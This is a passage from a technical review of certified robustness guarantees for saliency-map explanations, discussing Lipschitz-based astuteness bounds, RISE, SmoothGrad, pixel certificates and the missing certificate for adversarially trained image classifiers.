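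The probabilistic version has a gap because these explanations depend on the model's output for inputs with missing features, which may rarely occur in the data. A model could be constant on all real inputs but erratic whenever a feature is zero. It would meet the condition with any $L$, yet its explanations could still change abruptly. For SHAP, the theorem assumes that the data distribution includes inputs with missing features, but its guarantee is strongest when they are rare, which is when the condition constrains the model's behavior on them least. The paper claims that methods that remove one feature need no extra assumption, but this example contradicts that. The problem disappears if the Lipschitz condition holds everywhere, including at inputs with missing features.

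The guarantee is also weak for images, because $\lambda$ is $111L$ for CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz property with $r$ set to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as close. Measured astuteness was above the predicted bound in all 84 combinations of dataset, model and method, often by a wide margin, and they accept that the bound could be tighter. Training a four-layer network with a stricter limit on its Lipschitz constant raised astuteness. But $\lambda$ applies to raw scores, so part of that gain could come from smaller scores alone.

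RISE was the least astute of the three methods compared, though it had the most pixel certificates at the input. These results come from different datasets, but both could hold on the same one. RISE averages outputs, so a change in the model's overall confidence raises or lowers all the scores together. This increases the distance between two maps without changing their ranking.

### The missing certificate for adversarially trained networks

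None of the five guarantees covers the saliency map of an adversarially trained network. The first two cover a vote over noisy copies of the input, the stability results cover the prediction, and the astuteness theorems cover explanations built from the model's outputs. Astuteness guarantees also concern pairs of inputs drawn at random from the data, so they don't cover an image perturbed by an attacker. The bound of $2F/\sigma^2$ for SmoothGrad applies only after averaging.

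The related-work section of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations* lists several other certificates, but from its descriptions, none obviously fills the gap. Liu et al. tighten the top-$k$ bound for smoothed maps and extend it to other ways of measuring the perturbation. Lin et al. bound how much explanations based on removing features can change. Dhurandhar et al. search for a region around the input in which one explanation remains accurate enough.

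One older method may come closer. Levine and colleagues describe 2019 work by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that computes how far an input is from the edge of its linear region in a ReLU network. The saliency map is constant within that region, so the distance certifies the map itself, without smoothing. In the two-feature example, the distance would be 0.14 at $(1, 1.2)$ and 0.007 at $(1, 1.01)$. The method would also apply to an adversarially trained network, but that training doesn't aim to enlarge the linear regions, so there is no reason to expect the distance to be large.

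Levine and colleagues also tested adversarial training directly, on MNIST. They attacked the saliency maps of two small networks and measured what share of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The share was 58.5% for the adversarially trained network and 57.3% for the ordinary one, compared with 25% for two unrelated maps. The attack was large enough to change every pixel by about a third of a standard deviation if spread evenly, so the result is a poor guide to small perturbations, where the ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues did much better. When Levine and colleagues instead trained the network against attacks on the map, more than 80% of the top pixels stayed in the top quarter under the same attack, with only a slight loss of accuracy, though again without a certificate.

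Pixel certificates could still provide a fair test of adversarial training. They work for any classifier, and a pixel is certified when its rank remains stable under Gaussian noise. Rastogi's team found that the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks changed less under such noise, so a larger share of their pixels might be certified than in the 2025 study, where the share was near zero for the five classifiers.
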